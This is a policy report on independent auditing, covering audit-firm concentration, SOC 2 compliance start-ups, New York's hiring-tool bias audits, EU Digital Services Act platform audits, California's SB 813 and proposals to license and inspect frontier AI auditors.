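The evidence from financial auditing is mixed. In 2008 the US Government Accountability Office found that the four largest accounting firms audited 98% of public companies with annual revenue above $1 billion, but concluded that this did not call for immediate action. Boone, Khurana and Raman (2012) found that auditors in more concentrated American markets tolerated more manipulation of earnings, but Newton, Wang and Wilkins (2013) found that companies were more likely to have to correct their accounts in cities where auditors faced more competition.

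A study of 42 countries by Francis, Michas and Seavey (2013) may help reconcile these results. The four firms' clients reported higher-quality earnings where the four together had a larger share of the market, but lower-quality earnings where one or two of the four dominated the others. This suggests that a few large firms of similar size can do good work, and that a single dominant firm is more worrying. All these studies compare places that differ in many other ways, so none can settle the matter.

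Andersen's history shows that measuring an auditor's dependence on a client across the whole firm can miss the dependence of individual partners. Enron paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for non-audit work. This was less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, but Enron was a very important client for the Houston partners who handled its audit. A frontier audit firm could likewise have plenty of other income and still leave the decision about Orrery to a partner whose career depends on Orrery's developer.

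Concentration also makes it harder to punish an auditor. When US prosecutors pursued KPMG, one of the four remaining large firms, over illegal tax shelters in 2005, it paid $456 million and avoided a trial that could have left only three. Private lawsuits are slow. In March 2026, after six years in court, Deloitte agreed to finalise a $34 million settlement with shareholders over its audits of a company that had abandoned a nuclear power project. Bloomberg Government's *Investors Give Courts Fresh Look in Bid to Hold Auditors Liable* (2026) calls this one of the largest such settlements in a decade, at a time when official enforcement against auditors is stalling.

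### Security reports for start-ups

Sieve's maker will probably buy its audit in a market like the one for SOC 2 reports. For a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm examines how a company protects its customers' data, using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). A Type I report covers the design of the company's controls on one date, and a Type II report also covers whether they worked over a longer period. Many large businesses won't buy software from a start-up that doesn't have a SOC 2 report.

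Software companies have made these reports easier to produce. Their platforms connect to a start-up's systems, collect evidence such as who can open which database, and organise it for the accounting firm. Sacra's *$300M/year SOC 2 for AI* puts the annual recurring revenue of one such company, Vanta, at about $220 million at the time of its 2025 fundraising, and that of its rival Drata at $98 million in January 2025.

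Automation can make an audit better as well as cheaper, since daily readings from every server are better evidence than a few screenshots. But prices can fall so low that it is hard to see how they cover the auditor's judgement. According to *The Delve Scandal*, a blog post by the compliance vendor Captain Compliance, some customers of the start-up Delve paid only $6,000 to $15,000 for a package that included a Type II report, certification to the security standard ISO 27001 and compliance with US health privacy law. At an illustrative rate of $150 an hour, $6,000 would pay for 40 hours of work on the whole package, and fewer after the software company takes its share.

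In Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, an AICPA vice-president warns that some accounting firms rely too heavily on these platforms and don't apply the professional judgement that the standards require. Other accountants check the work of firms in the AICPA's peer review programme, but only once every three years, according to AICPA's *Peer Review Summary* (2025). In that time, a start-up could use an unreliable report to win dozens of contracts.

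In March 2026 an anonymous writer, DeepDelver, alleged in *Delve* (2026) that the start-up Delve produced fake evidence, wrote auditors' conclusions for them and used firms that approved reports without checking them. Delve's founders deny this and called the posts a smear campaign based on fabricated claims and selected screenshots, as The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) reported. The start-up accelerator Y Combinator removed Delve from its directory, which one founder described as "parting ways". Press coverage from March to May 2026 treats the accusations as unproven.

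Delve attributed the similarity between its clients' reports to standard industry templates, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*. Even if Delve did nothing wrong, the dispute shows that a customer would struggle to notice such similarity across hundreds of reports, because it normally sees only the report of the company it is buying from. Captain Compliance traces the discovery to a leaked spreadsheet with links to confidential drafts. Competition gave Delve's clients alternatives, but some well-known ones announced moves to rival platforms only after the leak.

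Customers may not want a strict report, either. Competition Policy International's *Looking at Credit Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens* quotes a warning that ratings quality has "surprisingly few friends", because issuers want high ratings and investors don't want downgrades. Similarly, a purchasing department that needs a SOC 2 report on file before it can close a deal has little reason to want a strict one. It would have more reason to care if it were held liable for the consequences, and IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) notes that liability may fall on companies that relied on flawed certificates.

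### What would make competition work for AI

The emissions tests are a good guide for products like Sieve because there will be many customers, frequent tests and plenty of auditors who also hope to sell advice. Competition should help if auditors cannot win customers by offering favourable results. A regulator or standards body could fix the method, such as the number of paired CVs and the largest acceptable gap in scores, and pay another firm to repeat a random sample of audits. Auditors would then have to compete on price and speed. AI auditors can cut their fees, which New York's garages could not do, but the SOC 2 market gives little reason to think that price competition alone protects quality.

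The difference between new and established garages points to a risk for frontier AI auditing. When the Illinois mandate begins in 2028, nearly every firm that audits frontier models will be new to the work, have few clients, and badly need more. These firms will be under the most pressure just as the public forms its first impression of what an AI audit is worth.

Mistakes in frontier audits, like those in credit ratings, come to light slowly. An auditor who wrongly accepts Orrery's protections against biological misuse may never be found out, because an attack may never happen. But a frontier auditor has much less power than a rating agency. Moody's could rate a company from its public accounts without permission and had thousands of other issuers to serve, whereas a frontier auditor needs the developer's permission and has few other potential clients.

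If three developers each provide 30% of an audit firm's profit, each is worth $3 million to the firm in the model. Leniency towards one of them gains the firm $1.1 million, twice the expected loss. Strictness would be more profitable only if the chance of exposure rose above 10%, or if the chance that the developer would leave fell below about 12%. A shortage of auditors could keep the chance of leaving low, because an unhappy developer would struggle to find a replacement. But where audits are voluntary, the developer can stop being audited altogether.

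The Illinois law will require the largest developers to be audited, but they can still change auditors every year. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement to prevent companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. Under American securities law, a listed company that changes its auditor must announce it within four business days and disclose any recent disagreements over accounting or the audit. A similar rule for AI developers would cost almost nothing, and the next auditor would know where to look. The rule would not help when an auditor gives way to keep a client, so somebody would still have to inspect the auditors' work.

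## What happened where audits of algorithms were already compulsory?

Two laws have forced companies to pay for independent audits of their algorithms. New York City began enforcing Local Law 144, which covers hiring tools, in July 2023. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires yearly audits of the largest online platforms, and the first reports came out in late 2024. In both cases, lawmakers ordered the audits before anyone had agreed how to do them. Auditors took the work, but many of their reports gave the public little information about whether the algorithms did harm.

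### New York's bias audit

Under New York City's Local Law 144, an employer may not use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen applicants in the city unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants that it uses the tool. The city passed the law in 2021, but its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection wrote two drafts of the rules and held two public hearings before finalizing them, CIO Dive reported.

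The core of the audit is a calculation. If a tool picks applicants, the auditor works out each group's selection rate, which is the share of its applicants who advance. If a tool gives scores, as Sieve does, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The auditor then calculates an impact ratio for each group:

*impact ratio* = the group's rate ÷ the rate of the group with the highest rate

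The auditor does this by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. Suppose the supermarket chain uses Sieve to score 1,000 applicants for jobs in New York and interviews the top 100.

| | Applicants | Above the median | Impact ratio in the audit | In the top 100 | Impact ratio for interviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 500 | 260 (52%) | 1.00 | 65 (13%) | 1.00 |
| Women | 500 | 240 (48%) | 0.92 | 35 (7%) | 0.54 |

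The audit would report a ratio of 0.92 for women. This looks fine under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb by which American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. But women were only about half as likely as men to get an interview, and the audit doesn't have to show this because it uses the median instead of the employer's own cut-off. Local Law 144 also sets no pass mark, so an employer could post a ratio of 0.54 and keep using the tool, although a rejected applicant might use the figure in a discrimination lawsuit.

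Missing data can change the result too. Suppose another 100 applicants did not give their sex. If they were all women who scored below the same median, the ratio in the audit would fall from 0.92 to 0.77. If they were all women who scored above it, women would have the higher rate, at 57%, and the audit would report 1.00 for women and 0.92 for men. The auditor has to state how many people the calculation leaves out, but not how much including them could change the result.

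Auditors may also pool data from several employers and many kinds of job. Dunham's *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (2026) describes a Stanford study of 4 million applications for 1,700 positions, all screened by one vendor's software. The averages hid bias in particular jobs, because a tool that favours a group for warehouse work and rejects it for finance work can look balanced overall. When the researchers applied the four-fifths rule to each position separately, they found that 26% of Black applicants and 15% of Asian applicants had applied for at least one position where the tool disadvantaged their group.

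#### Who may do it

The rules in the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) define an independent auditor as someone capable of objective and impartial judgement. The auditor cannot have helped to use, develop or distribute the tool. During the audit, the auditor cannot work for the employer or vendor, or have a direct or material indirect financial interest in either. An auditor needs no licence, accreditation or training. A vendor can commission the audit and pass it to its customers, but each employer remains responsible for ensuring that an audit is done.

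The rules leave much to the auditor's discretion. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that auditors must decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

### Where were all the audits?

Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for the documents that Local Law 144 requires. Only 18 employers had posted a bias audit, and 13 had posted a notice to applicants.

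Outsiders cannot tell whether the other employers were breaking the law. Some may not use such tools. Others may have decided that theirs fall outside the rules, which cover a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule human judgement. The supermarket chain could say that its managers read every CV and give Sieve's score no more weight than work experience. It would then need no audit, and an applicant would have no way to check the claim. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because the absence of an audit is not evidence of either compliance or non-compliance.

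Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners who worked under the law. They concluded that industry lobbying had narrowed the definition of a covered tool so far that most companies considered themselves exempt. Auditors struggled to get data from employers and vendors, and disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor. The researchers found people calling themselves auditors in four roles. They also criticised the idea behind the law, because publishing a ratio does not stop an employer from using a biased tool.

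For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit posted up to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports by 11 auditors. Three specialist firms, Holistic AI, DCI Consulting Group and BABL AI, wrote more than half of the reports. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had a published audit, although more than 98% used software to track applicants, according to an industry report.

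The quality of the audits varied widely. Race or sex was missing for some applicants in 83% of them, and several had more applicants with missing data than with complete data. Auditors could use invented test data when real data were too scarce, and at least one generated applicants' scores with a random number function, so the results did not describe the tool. In 54% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was above 1, which is impossible under the official definition. Auditors could disagree about which group to use for comparison even though the formula was only one line long.

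Slightly more than half of the audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8, although Wright and colleagues had found that 96% of individual ratios were above it. The two findings are consistent because each audit reports many ratios. Missing data make both figures hard to trust. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the ratios for which they had the necessary information could be below 0.8, under the extreme assumption that all the unidentified applicants belonged to the group in question and had been rejected. If the unidentified applicants had the same mix of groups as everyone else, the share would be 28%.

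### A regulator that missed most of the problems

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement of the law "ineffective". The department waited for complaints, but most applicants cannot know when they have grounds to complain. Operators on the city's hotline also sent 75% of the test calls made by the Comptroller's staff to the wrong place.

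The department reviewed 32 published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). When the department judged possible violations, it did not use its own enforcement workbook or consult the city's technology office, although both were available.

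Penalties under the law start at $500 and rise to as much as $1,500 for later violations, and each day of use counts separately, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips. An employer that used an unaudited tool for a year could in theory owe almost $550,000. But Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they published in June 2025, so employers had little reason to expect a fine.

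The city has since promised to train staff, direct complaints properly, and interview employers or ask for demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. It also has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has a larger budget, more staff and a new division for research and data analysis. The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. Levine's early priorities also include pricing and subscriptions, so the new staff will have to divide their time between these and hiring audits. New York City's *Local Law No. 25*, passed in 2026, orders a study of how automated tools affect employees.

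These changes should produce more audits and fewer careless ones. They don't change the formula, the freedom to pool data, or the employer's power to decide whether it is covered.

### Europe's audits of large platforms

The DSA covers online services generally, but only those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must have yearly audits. Article 37, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, requires the platform to pay for the audits, which cover its duties under the Act and any codes of conduct it has joined. The duties range from giving users a point of contact to assessing "systemic risks", such as the spread of illegal content or harm to children. The platform must give auditors access to relevant data and premises and answer their questions.

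For each duty, the auditor gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and any opinion other than "positive" must include recommendations. The platform must then publish a response explaining what it will do, or why it won't follow the recommendations.

The DSA's rules on independence are stricter than those in Illinois. In the 12 months before the audit, an auditor cannot have sold the platform other services related to the subject of the audit, and it must promise not to do so for 12 months afterwards. It cannot audit the same platform under the DSA for more than ten years in a row, or accept a fee that depends on the result.

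#### Who won the work

Three of the largest accounting firms, EY, KPMG and Deloitte, did 17 of the first 19 audits. The exceptions were the audits of X, which hired the consulting firm FTI, and Wikipedia, which hired Holistic AI, one of the busiest auditors in New York. EY alone audited Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, Pinterest and Snapchat, according to DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025). Tech Policy Press' *5 things to know about the Digital Services Act's first risk assessments* notes that many of the accounting firms already had relationships with the platforms. The rules allow this as long as the other work is unrelated to the audit.

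There is no reliable public figure for what the audits cost. The first round tested each service against 178 obligations, according to Deloitte's *Spotlight on Year 1 DSA Audit Outcomes*. If we assume, for illustration only, that each obligation took 20 hours, one audit would need 3,560 hours, a little more than the 3,000 assumed earlier for an AAL-2 audit of a frontier developer. At $150 an hour it would cost about $530,000, and a large accounting firm probably charges more. Google could easily afford that, but the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia has to have the same kind of audit.

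#### What the auditors concluded

In the first round of audits, 18 of the 19 services received a negative report, according to Compact's *From regulation to reality*. One failed obligation is normally enough to make the overall opinion negative, though. Auditors gave a positive opinion on 72% of individual obligations and a negative one on 11%, according to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026). KPMG sells these audits, so it has an interest in the system looking useful.

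Neither figure is easy to compare across platforms because auditors tested the same duty in different ways. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* looked at how eight platforms let influencers label paid posts. All eight passed, although their auditors read the rule differently and some tested compliance much more thoroughly than others. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026), which compared first-round reports on social media, also found that audits varied in method and technical depth.

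The systemic risk duties caused the most trouble because the Act tells platforms to identify and reduce these risks, but no agreed benchmark showed how much reduction was enough. In *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, Albert (2025) read all 19 reports and found that auditors mostly checked procedures. They checked whether a platform had documented a risk assessment and linked each risk to a countermeasure, but rarely whether the countermeasure worked.

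For example, a platform must assess the risks before it launches a feature likely to have a "critical impact" on them. To name a feature that should have triggered an assessment, an auditor would first have had to decide what "critical" meant. Auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search instead recommended clearer internal policies, which left the platforms to write much of the standard by which auditors would judge them.

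#### X changes its auditor

Auditors were even more cautious when the Commission was already investigating a platform. An industry group whose members include EY, KPMG, Deloitte and BDO advised them to withhold an opinion in many such cases, because the Commission might have evidence they had not seen. As a result, AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok received no opinion on their main risk duties in the first round. The auditors' caution was reasonable, because contradicting the Commission's conclusions could expose them to legal claims, but withholding opinions left the public without an independent assessment of the platforms that most needed one.

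FTI ignored the industry group's advice to give no conclusion on duties under investigation, and gave X the only negative opinions on systemic risk in the first round. X had not properly assessed how its recommendation system, advertising and moderation affected the risks, and it did not produce a separate assessment of data-related risks that it said existed. X declined to follow FTI's recommendations, arguing that the Commission might disagree with them. For the second round, X hired BDO, which followed the industry group's advice.

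Albert treats this as a sign that a platform can replace an inconvenient auditor. The episode closely fits the theory of opinion shopping, although it doesn't prove X's motive. Companies change auditors for many reasons, and some EU rules on financial audits require them to. Of the 19 original services, only X and AliExpress changed auditors between the first two rounds. X could also predict BDO's position without asking for any favour, because the industry group had published it.

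### What later rounds changed

In the second round, positive opinions on individual obligations rose from 72% to 79%, and negative ones fell from 11% to 6%. KPMG attributes part of the improvement to better risk procedures. Some of it is probably real, because platforms had a year to fix simple faults such as missing translations of their terms. But other changes in the results are hard to explain by safety. Wikipedia went from having no negative opinions to having the highest share of them. BDO gave X a negative overall opinion because of the number of open investigations, while Facebook and Instagram received no overall opinion for the same reason.

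The third set of reports began to appear in late 2026. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) found that most companies now compare their protections for children with guidelines that the Commission published in July 2025. This gives auditors a standard other than the company's own policies. Pornhub again refused to verify the age of all its users, arguing that this would drive people to less safe sites. FTI, its auditor, rejected the argument and rated it non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. FTI had been just as firm with X before any such guidelines existed, so the choice of auditor may matter as much as the guidelines.

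Enforcement has also become more serious. By December 2026 the Commission had imposed DSA fines totalling €870 million, including €550 million on AliExpress and €120 million on X, according to *EU's Six-Week DSA Review Risks Becoming a Box-Ticking Exercise* (Scott, 2026). The Commission based the fines on its own investigations. Audits may help it decide what to investigate, but there is little public evidence of how often they do. On 4 December the Commission opened a six-week consultation on how well the Act has worked.

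A frontier developer will soon have to undergo these audits. In August 2026 the Commission added ChatGPT to the services under the strictest rules, after OpenAI declared 159.1 million users in the EU. OpenAI must comply by the end of December, according to *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (Rijo, 2026). The first compulsory audit should follow about a year later, which may be around the time the Illinois duty begins. The European audit will look at illegal content, children's safety and similar risks, and won't necessarily test whether the underlying model could help someone build a weapon.

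### Ordering audits before standards exist

| | New York City | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | A precise formula, but no pass mark and few rules on data | Clear for simple duties, vague for systemic risks |
| Access | Depends on what employers and vendors provide | Legal right to relevant data, premises and answers |
| Enforcement | Driven by complaints; the city found one problem in 32 audits | Commission investigations, with €870 million in fines by December 2026 |
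| Auditors | 11 found by late 2024, mainly specialists | Three accounting firms did 17 of the first 19 audits |
| Small firms | No exemption by size, but employers can share a vendor's audit | Only services with 45 million users need an audit |

Neither system broke down for lack of auditors. This weakens the argument that a legislature must wait for a mature profession before requiring audits, although examining Orrery takes much rarer skills than calculating impact ratios. The greater danger is that auditors will sign their reports on time but include little of value in them.

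New York's experience also shows that precise criteria are not enough, because the city specified the arithmetic but left open the choices that determine the result. A better rule for Sieve would ban invented scores and require auditors to use the employer's actual cut-off, report each kind of job separately, and show how much missing data could change the result. These changes need no new science, and most would add only a few hours to an audit. Small employers would still need help with the data, because many do not record applicants' race or sex, as PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring* reported.

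The European problem is more relevant to frontier models. Nobody can yet write a formula for acceptable catastrophic risk, so the first Illinois auditors will probably do what the DSA auditors did and compare a company's conduct with its own documents. That is a tolerable start if a public body reads the first reports, identifies where the auditors disagreed, and issues guidance before the next round. The Commission has done this for children's safety, but Illinois has not given any agency the job.

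A legislature can fix some of the other faults from the start. It can publish a list of the companies that must be audited, as Illinois plans to do with developers that file disclosure statements, so that people can tell whether a company without a report was required to have one. It can collect the reports in one place, which would have spared Gerchick and colleagues most of their searching and stopped employers from replacing old audits with new ones at the same web address. It can also specify whether an auditor must still reach a conclusion while the government is investigating the auditee. Without such a rule, an investigation into Orrery's developer could leave the public with no audit opinion on the subject under investigation.

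## Who should license, pay and discipline AI auditors?

New York City let almost anyone act as a bias auditor and let employers and vendors choose and pay their auditors. It apparently punished nobody when an auditor filled a report with random scores. Illinois will not license the auditors of frontier AI developers either, and will let the developers choose them. Reformers have proposed stricter arrangements but disagree about how much power private firms should have, what a company should gain by passing an audit, and who should pay for it.

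### Private regulators under licence

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) proposes the most ambitious design. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar, and Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, which the design would regulate. They argue that legislatures lack the technical knowledge to write detailed rules for AI, and that if industry bodies write the rules instead, unelected people will decide how much risk the public should bear.

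Hadfield and Clark propose that the government set the required outcome, either as a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or as a principle, such as no unjustified discrimination in hiring. The government would then license several private regulators, each of which must show that its methods achieve the outcome. Every company in the field would have to hire one of these regulators.

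Sieve's maker, for example, would choose a licensed regulator and sign a contract to follow its rules. The regulator might require a daily feed of Sieve's scores and use its own software to check them for bias. It could also fine Sieve's maker, which no ordinary auditor can do. The government would check results across all the regulator's clients, and could suspend or revoke the regulator's licence if those results were poor.

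The private regulators would compete on cost and efficiency. In theory they could not compete by being lenient, because each would have to achieve the same outcome to keep its licence. Hadfield and Clark hope this competition would attract investment in new ways of supervising AI, which they think governments are unlikely to develop.

The main difficulty is that the government has to be able to measure the outcome. Car accidents are common enough to reveal a bad regulator within a year or two, but AI catastrophes are not. If a lax regulator's clients had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, the regulator would have a 77% chance of a clean record after five years. A good regulator whose clients had a 1% chance would have a 95% chance, and the government could not safely wait long enough to tell the two apart.

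Hadfield and Clark offer a partial answer: governments can test the regulators directly. In their example of drones with facial recognition, officials try to break into the software to see whether the regulator's procedures stop them. For frontier models, officials could plant a weakness in a test version of Orrery and see whether the regulator found it. This would show whether the regulator was competent, but not how much risk remained in the real model.

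The market also has to be large enough for several regulators, but there may be only 5 to 15 large frontier developers. Companies must be able to switch between regulators easily. *Both eyes open* (2023), which uses game theory to model a regulatory market, asks whether start-ups founded by former AI developers could survive, or whether AI companies would buy them and existing institutions would divide up the business.

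The same work warns against paying private regulators only when they catch unsafe behaviour. Companies would adjust their conduct to how hard the regulators were looking, and regulators would then have little reason to improve their methods. The work recommends that governments instead reward regulators by default and withhold the reward from any that missed a problem they should have caught, which again requires somebody to check the regulators' work.

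### Should passing an audit protect a company in court?

California's SB 813 began as a similar but voluntary scheme. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification organisations, sponsored the bill. No company would have to hire a verifier, so the 2025 bill offered protection from lawsuits to those that did.

Under that bill, the Attorney General would have designated private bodies for three-year terms, after judging their plans for assessing AI. The bodies would have certified that developers took "heightened care" to prevent injury and property damage. Supporters, including a group of academics and civil society experts, argued that independent experts could update safety standards faster than a government agency while answering to elected officials. The public would have given up some of its right to sue after an accident in return for more care beforehand.

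Suppose that Orrery gives a warehouse owner bad advice about storing batteries and the building burns down. The owner sues Orrery's developer for carelessness. The three versions of SB 813 would treat the case very differently:

| Version | Effect of a certificate or audit | What it means for the warehouse owner |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 bill | Complete defence for a certified model, except against claims of intentional misconduct | The owner loses, even if the developer was careless |
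| After the April 2025 amendments | The court presumes that the developer took due care, but contrary evidence can defeat the presumption | The owner can win with evidence of carelessness |
| Law as signed, September 2026 | The audit is relevant evidence but doesn't decide the case | The court weighs the audit with everything else |

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), a staff analysis of the March version, strongly criticised the complete defence. The defence would have protected companies that used a certified model as well as its developer. A taxi company could have noticed serious faults in its certified driving software, kept its cars on the road, and owed nothing to the family of a pedestrian killed by one of those cars. Companies would also have had a reason to avoid looking for dangers, because knowing about them might make the harm seem intentional.

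The analysis also warned that certifiers competing for clients would lower their standards, which might start a "race to the bottom". The bill's only penalty for a bad certifier was the loss of its status. Each certifier would have audited its own independence from the industry, and the Attorney General could not have changed the certifier's plan. Fathom, which was promoting the bill, said it was one of only a handful of organisations likely to qualify, so the law could have brought it business.

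The Consumer Attorneys of California, a trade group for plaintiffs' lawyers, argued that no shield was needed. A developer can already tell a court that it followed a respected safety standard, and the court can decide whether the standard was good enough. These lawyers earn their living from lawsuits, but their argument is sound, and it is close to the rule California finally adopted.

The amended presumption would probably have changed less than either side feared. Someone who sues for negligence normally has to prove carelessness anyway, and the same evidence could have defeated the presumption. It might mainly have discouraged weak cases and made certificates easier to sell.

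Brundage and colleagues, one of whom works at Fathom, think the case for a shield is strongest when a user deliberately misuses a model in a way that even the best safeguards could not plausibly have prevented. They think a broad shield in return for a shallow audit would leave almost everyone worse off. A shield limited to such misuse is more defensible, but somebody would still have to decide what the best safeguards were.

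The law as signed avoids the worst danger, that one lenient certificate could cancel the rights of everyone a product harmed. As a result, though, it gives companies little reason to volunteer. Other critics of the 2025 bill, including the Children's Advocacy Institute, favored the simpler approach of making regulation compulsory.

### The Chamber of Commerce's objections

The California Chamber of Commerce objected that the 2025 bill didn't make clear what an auditor was supposed to check. It asked for objective definitions of terms such as "significant harm", "heightened care" and "acceptable mitigation of risk". Vague terms are a problem for safety as well as business, because if two verifiers honestly disagree about what risk is acceptable, Orrery's developer can hire the more lenient one.

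In *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection answered the general complaint that AI auditing lacked standards and resources. They pointed to firms such as Holistic AI, Rocket-Hire and BABL AI, which audit hiring tools for New York, and to professional certificates for individuals. But this shows only that people will sell audits when a law requires them. New York's auditors could not agree on which group to use for comparison in a one-line formula, so the Chamber was right that standards are still needed even when auditors are available.

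The Chamber also questioned who had the expertise to supervise auditors. In 2025 it said the Attorney General's office was the wrong choice because the job needed technical knowledge. In 2026 it contrasted the proposed seven-member commission with established standards bodies, which bring together thousands of specialists over many years. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) responded to this criticism by suggesting more staff or specialist working groups, and formal rule-making with public comment. Legislators adopted the working groups.

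Working groups are a good option for fields such as medicine and finance, where specialists already exist, but a weaker one for frontier models. Established bodies reach consensus slowly, so auditors would be applying rules written for models that nobody uses any more. The people who know most about current models also often work for the companies under audit. Engineers from rival companies may catch each other's self-serving proposals in these groups, but they could also agree on standards that suit them all.

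Better standards from California would not satisfy some opponents. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed the final bills because they created a separate Californian system while national and international standards were still developing, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI supported both bills. A year earlier, the Alliance had urged legislators to consider impact assessments instead of third-party audits, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). A company can do an impact assessment itself, which saves money but gives outsiders no independent check.

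### An inspector for the auditors

After Enron collapsed, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to supervise the firms that audit listed companies. The board registers audit firms, writes auditing standards, inspects samples of finished audits, and can fine firms or bar them from auditing listed companies. It inspects firms annually if they have more than 100 listed clients, and most smaller ones at least every three years. A federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), appoints the board's members and approves its standards and budget.

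Brundage and colleagues want a similar nonprofit body for frontier AI. It would pay higher salaries than the government so it could compete for experts, but the government would have the final say on its standards. Most proposals to check auditors rely on reading their files. This body could also give a separate auditor the same access as the first and ask it to repeat the audit. It could then measure how often two auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence, which nobody knows for frontier AI.

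Such a body could do harm if it wrote rigid rules, because companies would learn to pass the tests without becoming safer and models would change faster than the rules. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the goals of an audit stable and letting the methods change. To prevent the industry or a single government from controlling the body, they suggest varied funding and a board with strong representation from outside the AI and audit industries and members appointed by several governments. These safeguards could also make the body slow to set up. Until it exists, they suggest that companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers pay for public reviews of audit quality.

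#### Did inspections improve financial audits?

DeFond and Lennox (2011), in *The effect of SOX on small auditor exits and audit quality*, found that more than 600 audit firms with fewer than 100 SEC-registered clients left the market after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. On average, they were worse than the firms that stayed. They were more likely to have avoided PCAOB inspections or broken its rules, and their reviews contained more serious criticisms. Their former clients then got stricter audits from new auditors, who were more likely to warn that a company might not survive the next year.

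DeFond and Lennox conclude that inspections raised quality by pushing out weak auditors. But the 2002 law also changed many other things, so some firms may have left because of its general cost. A comparison across countries gives firmer evidence that inspections raise quality. Some governments did not let the PCAOB inspect local auditors with clients listed in the US. Lamoreaux (2016) found that auditors open to inspection issued more warnings about failing companies and reported more weaknesses in financial controls than those the PCAOB could not inspect.

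Losing weak auditors could do more harm in frontier AI. If inspections drove out a third of the 48,000 expert hours a year estimated earlier, the remaining 32,000 would be barely enough for ten annual audits at AAL-2. Inspections might also drive out the wrong organisations. An inspector that mainly checked paperwork would favour a large accounting firm that keeps perfect files but misses dangerous abilities over a small laboratory that is excellent at finding them but keeps poor records.

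When the PCAOB criticises a firm's quality controls, it keeps the criticism private for a year and publishes it only if the firm has not fixed the problem. An inspector of AI auditors could do the same in its first few years, but should act immediately against any that invent evidence. It could also let small laboratories work under a lead auditor that handles the records.

Repeating part of each audit would cost fairly little. An inspector would need 3,000 hours a year, or two and a half full-time experts, to repeat a random tenth of the work in ten AAL-2 audits. In the earlier example of an audit firm with three dominant clients, the firm gained from leniency because the chance of exposure was only 5%. If the inspector always found a hidden problem when it repeated the relevant test, that chance would rise to about 14.5%. The firm's expected loss from leniency would then be about $1.6 million,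 more than the $1.1 million gain.

The inspector would also need to keep its inspection plans secret from the firms it inspects. Former PCAOB staff at KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect, and KPMG staff used them to improve the files beforehand. KPMG paid the SEC $50 million in 2019 to settle the case. A frontier inspector would recruit from the same few hundred people as the auditors and developers, so similar leaks would be a constant risk. It should choose which audits to inspect late in the process and tell very few people.

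#### When auditors fear lawsuits

Auditors can be too afraid of being sued, as well as too lenient. A developer might sue over a critical report that hurt its share price, and a small audit firm could go bankrupt defending a finding it made in good faith. Brundage and colleagues worry that auditors will refuse to audit the most dangerous models for this reason, and propose legal protection for those who follow established good practice.

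Auditors' legal protection should be narrow. If the law protected Orrery's developer for passing an audit and its auditor for following the usual steps, the victims of a disaster Orrery caused would have nobody to sue. Protecting honest auditors from retaliation by clients is easier to justify than protecting them from lawsuits by people harmed by their mistakes.

### Tests that governments should do themselves

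Private auditors need not do every part of an audit. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine audit regimes, eight of them American, in fields including aviation, nuclear cybersecurity, medical software and company accounts. For each regime, it examined whether a public or a private body designed the audit, collected the evidence and judged that evidence.

Public bodies did more of the checking where a failure could badly hurt outsiders, the risks were poorly understood, checks were expensive or the information was sensitive. They also did more of it in industries with only a few large companies. US officials take part in every step of certifying an aircraft. For devices that emit radio waves, private bodies collect and judge the evidence under official supervision.

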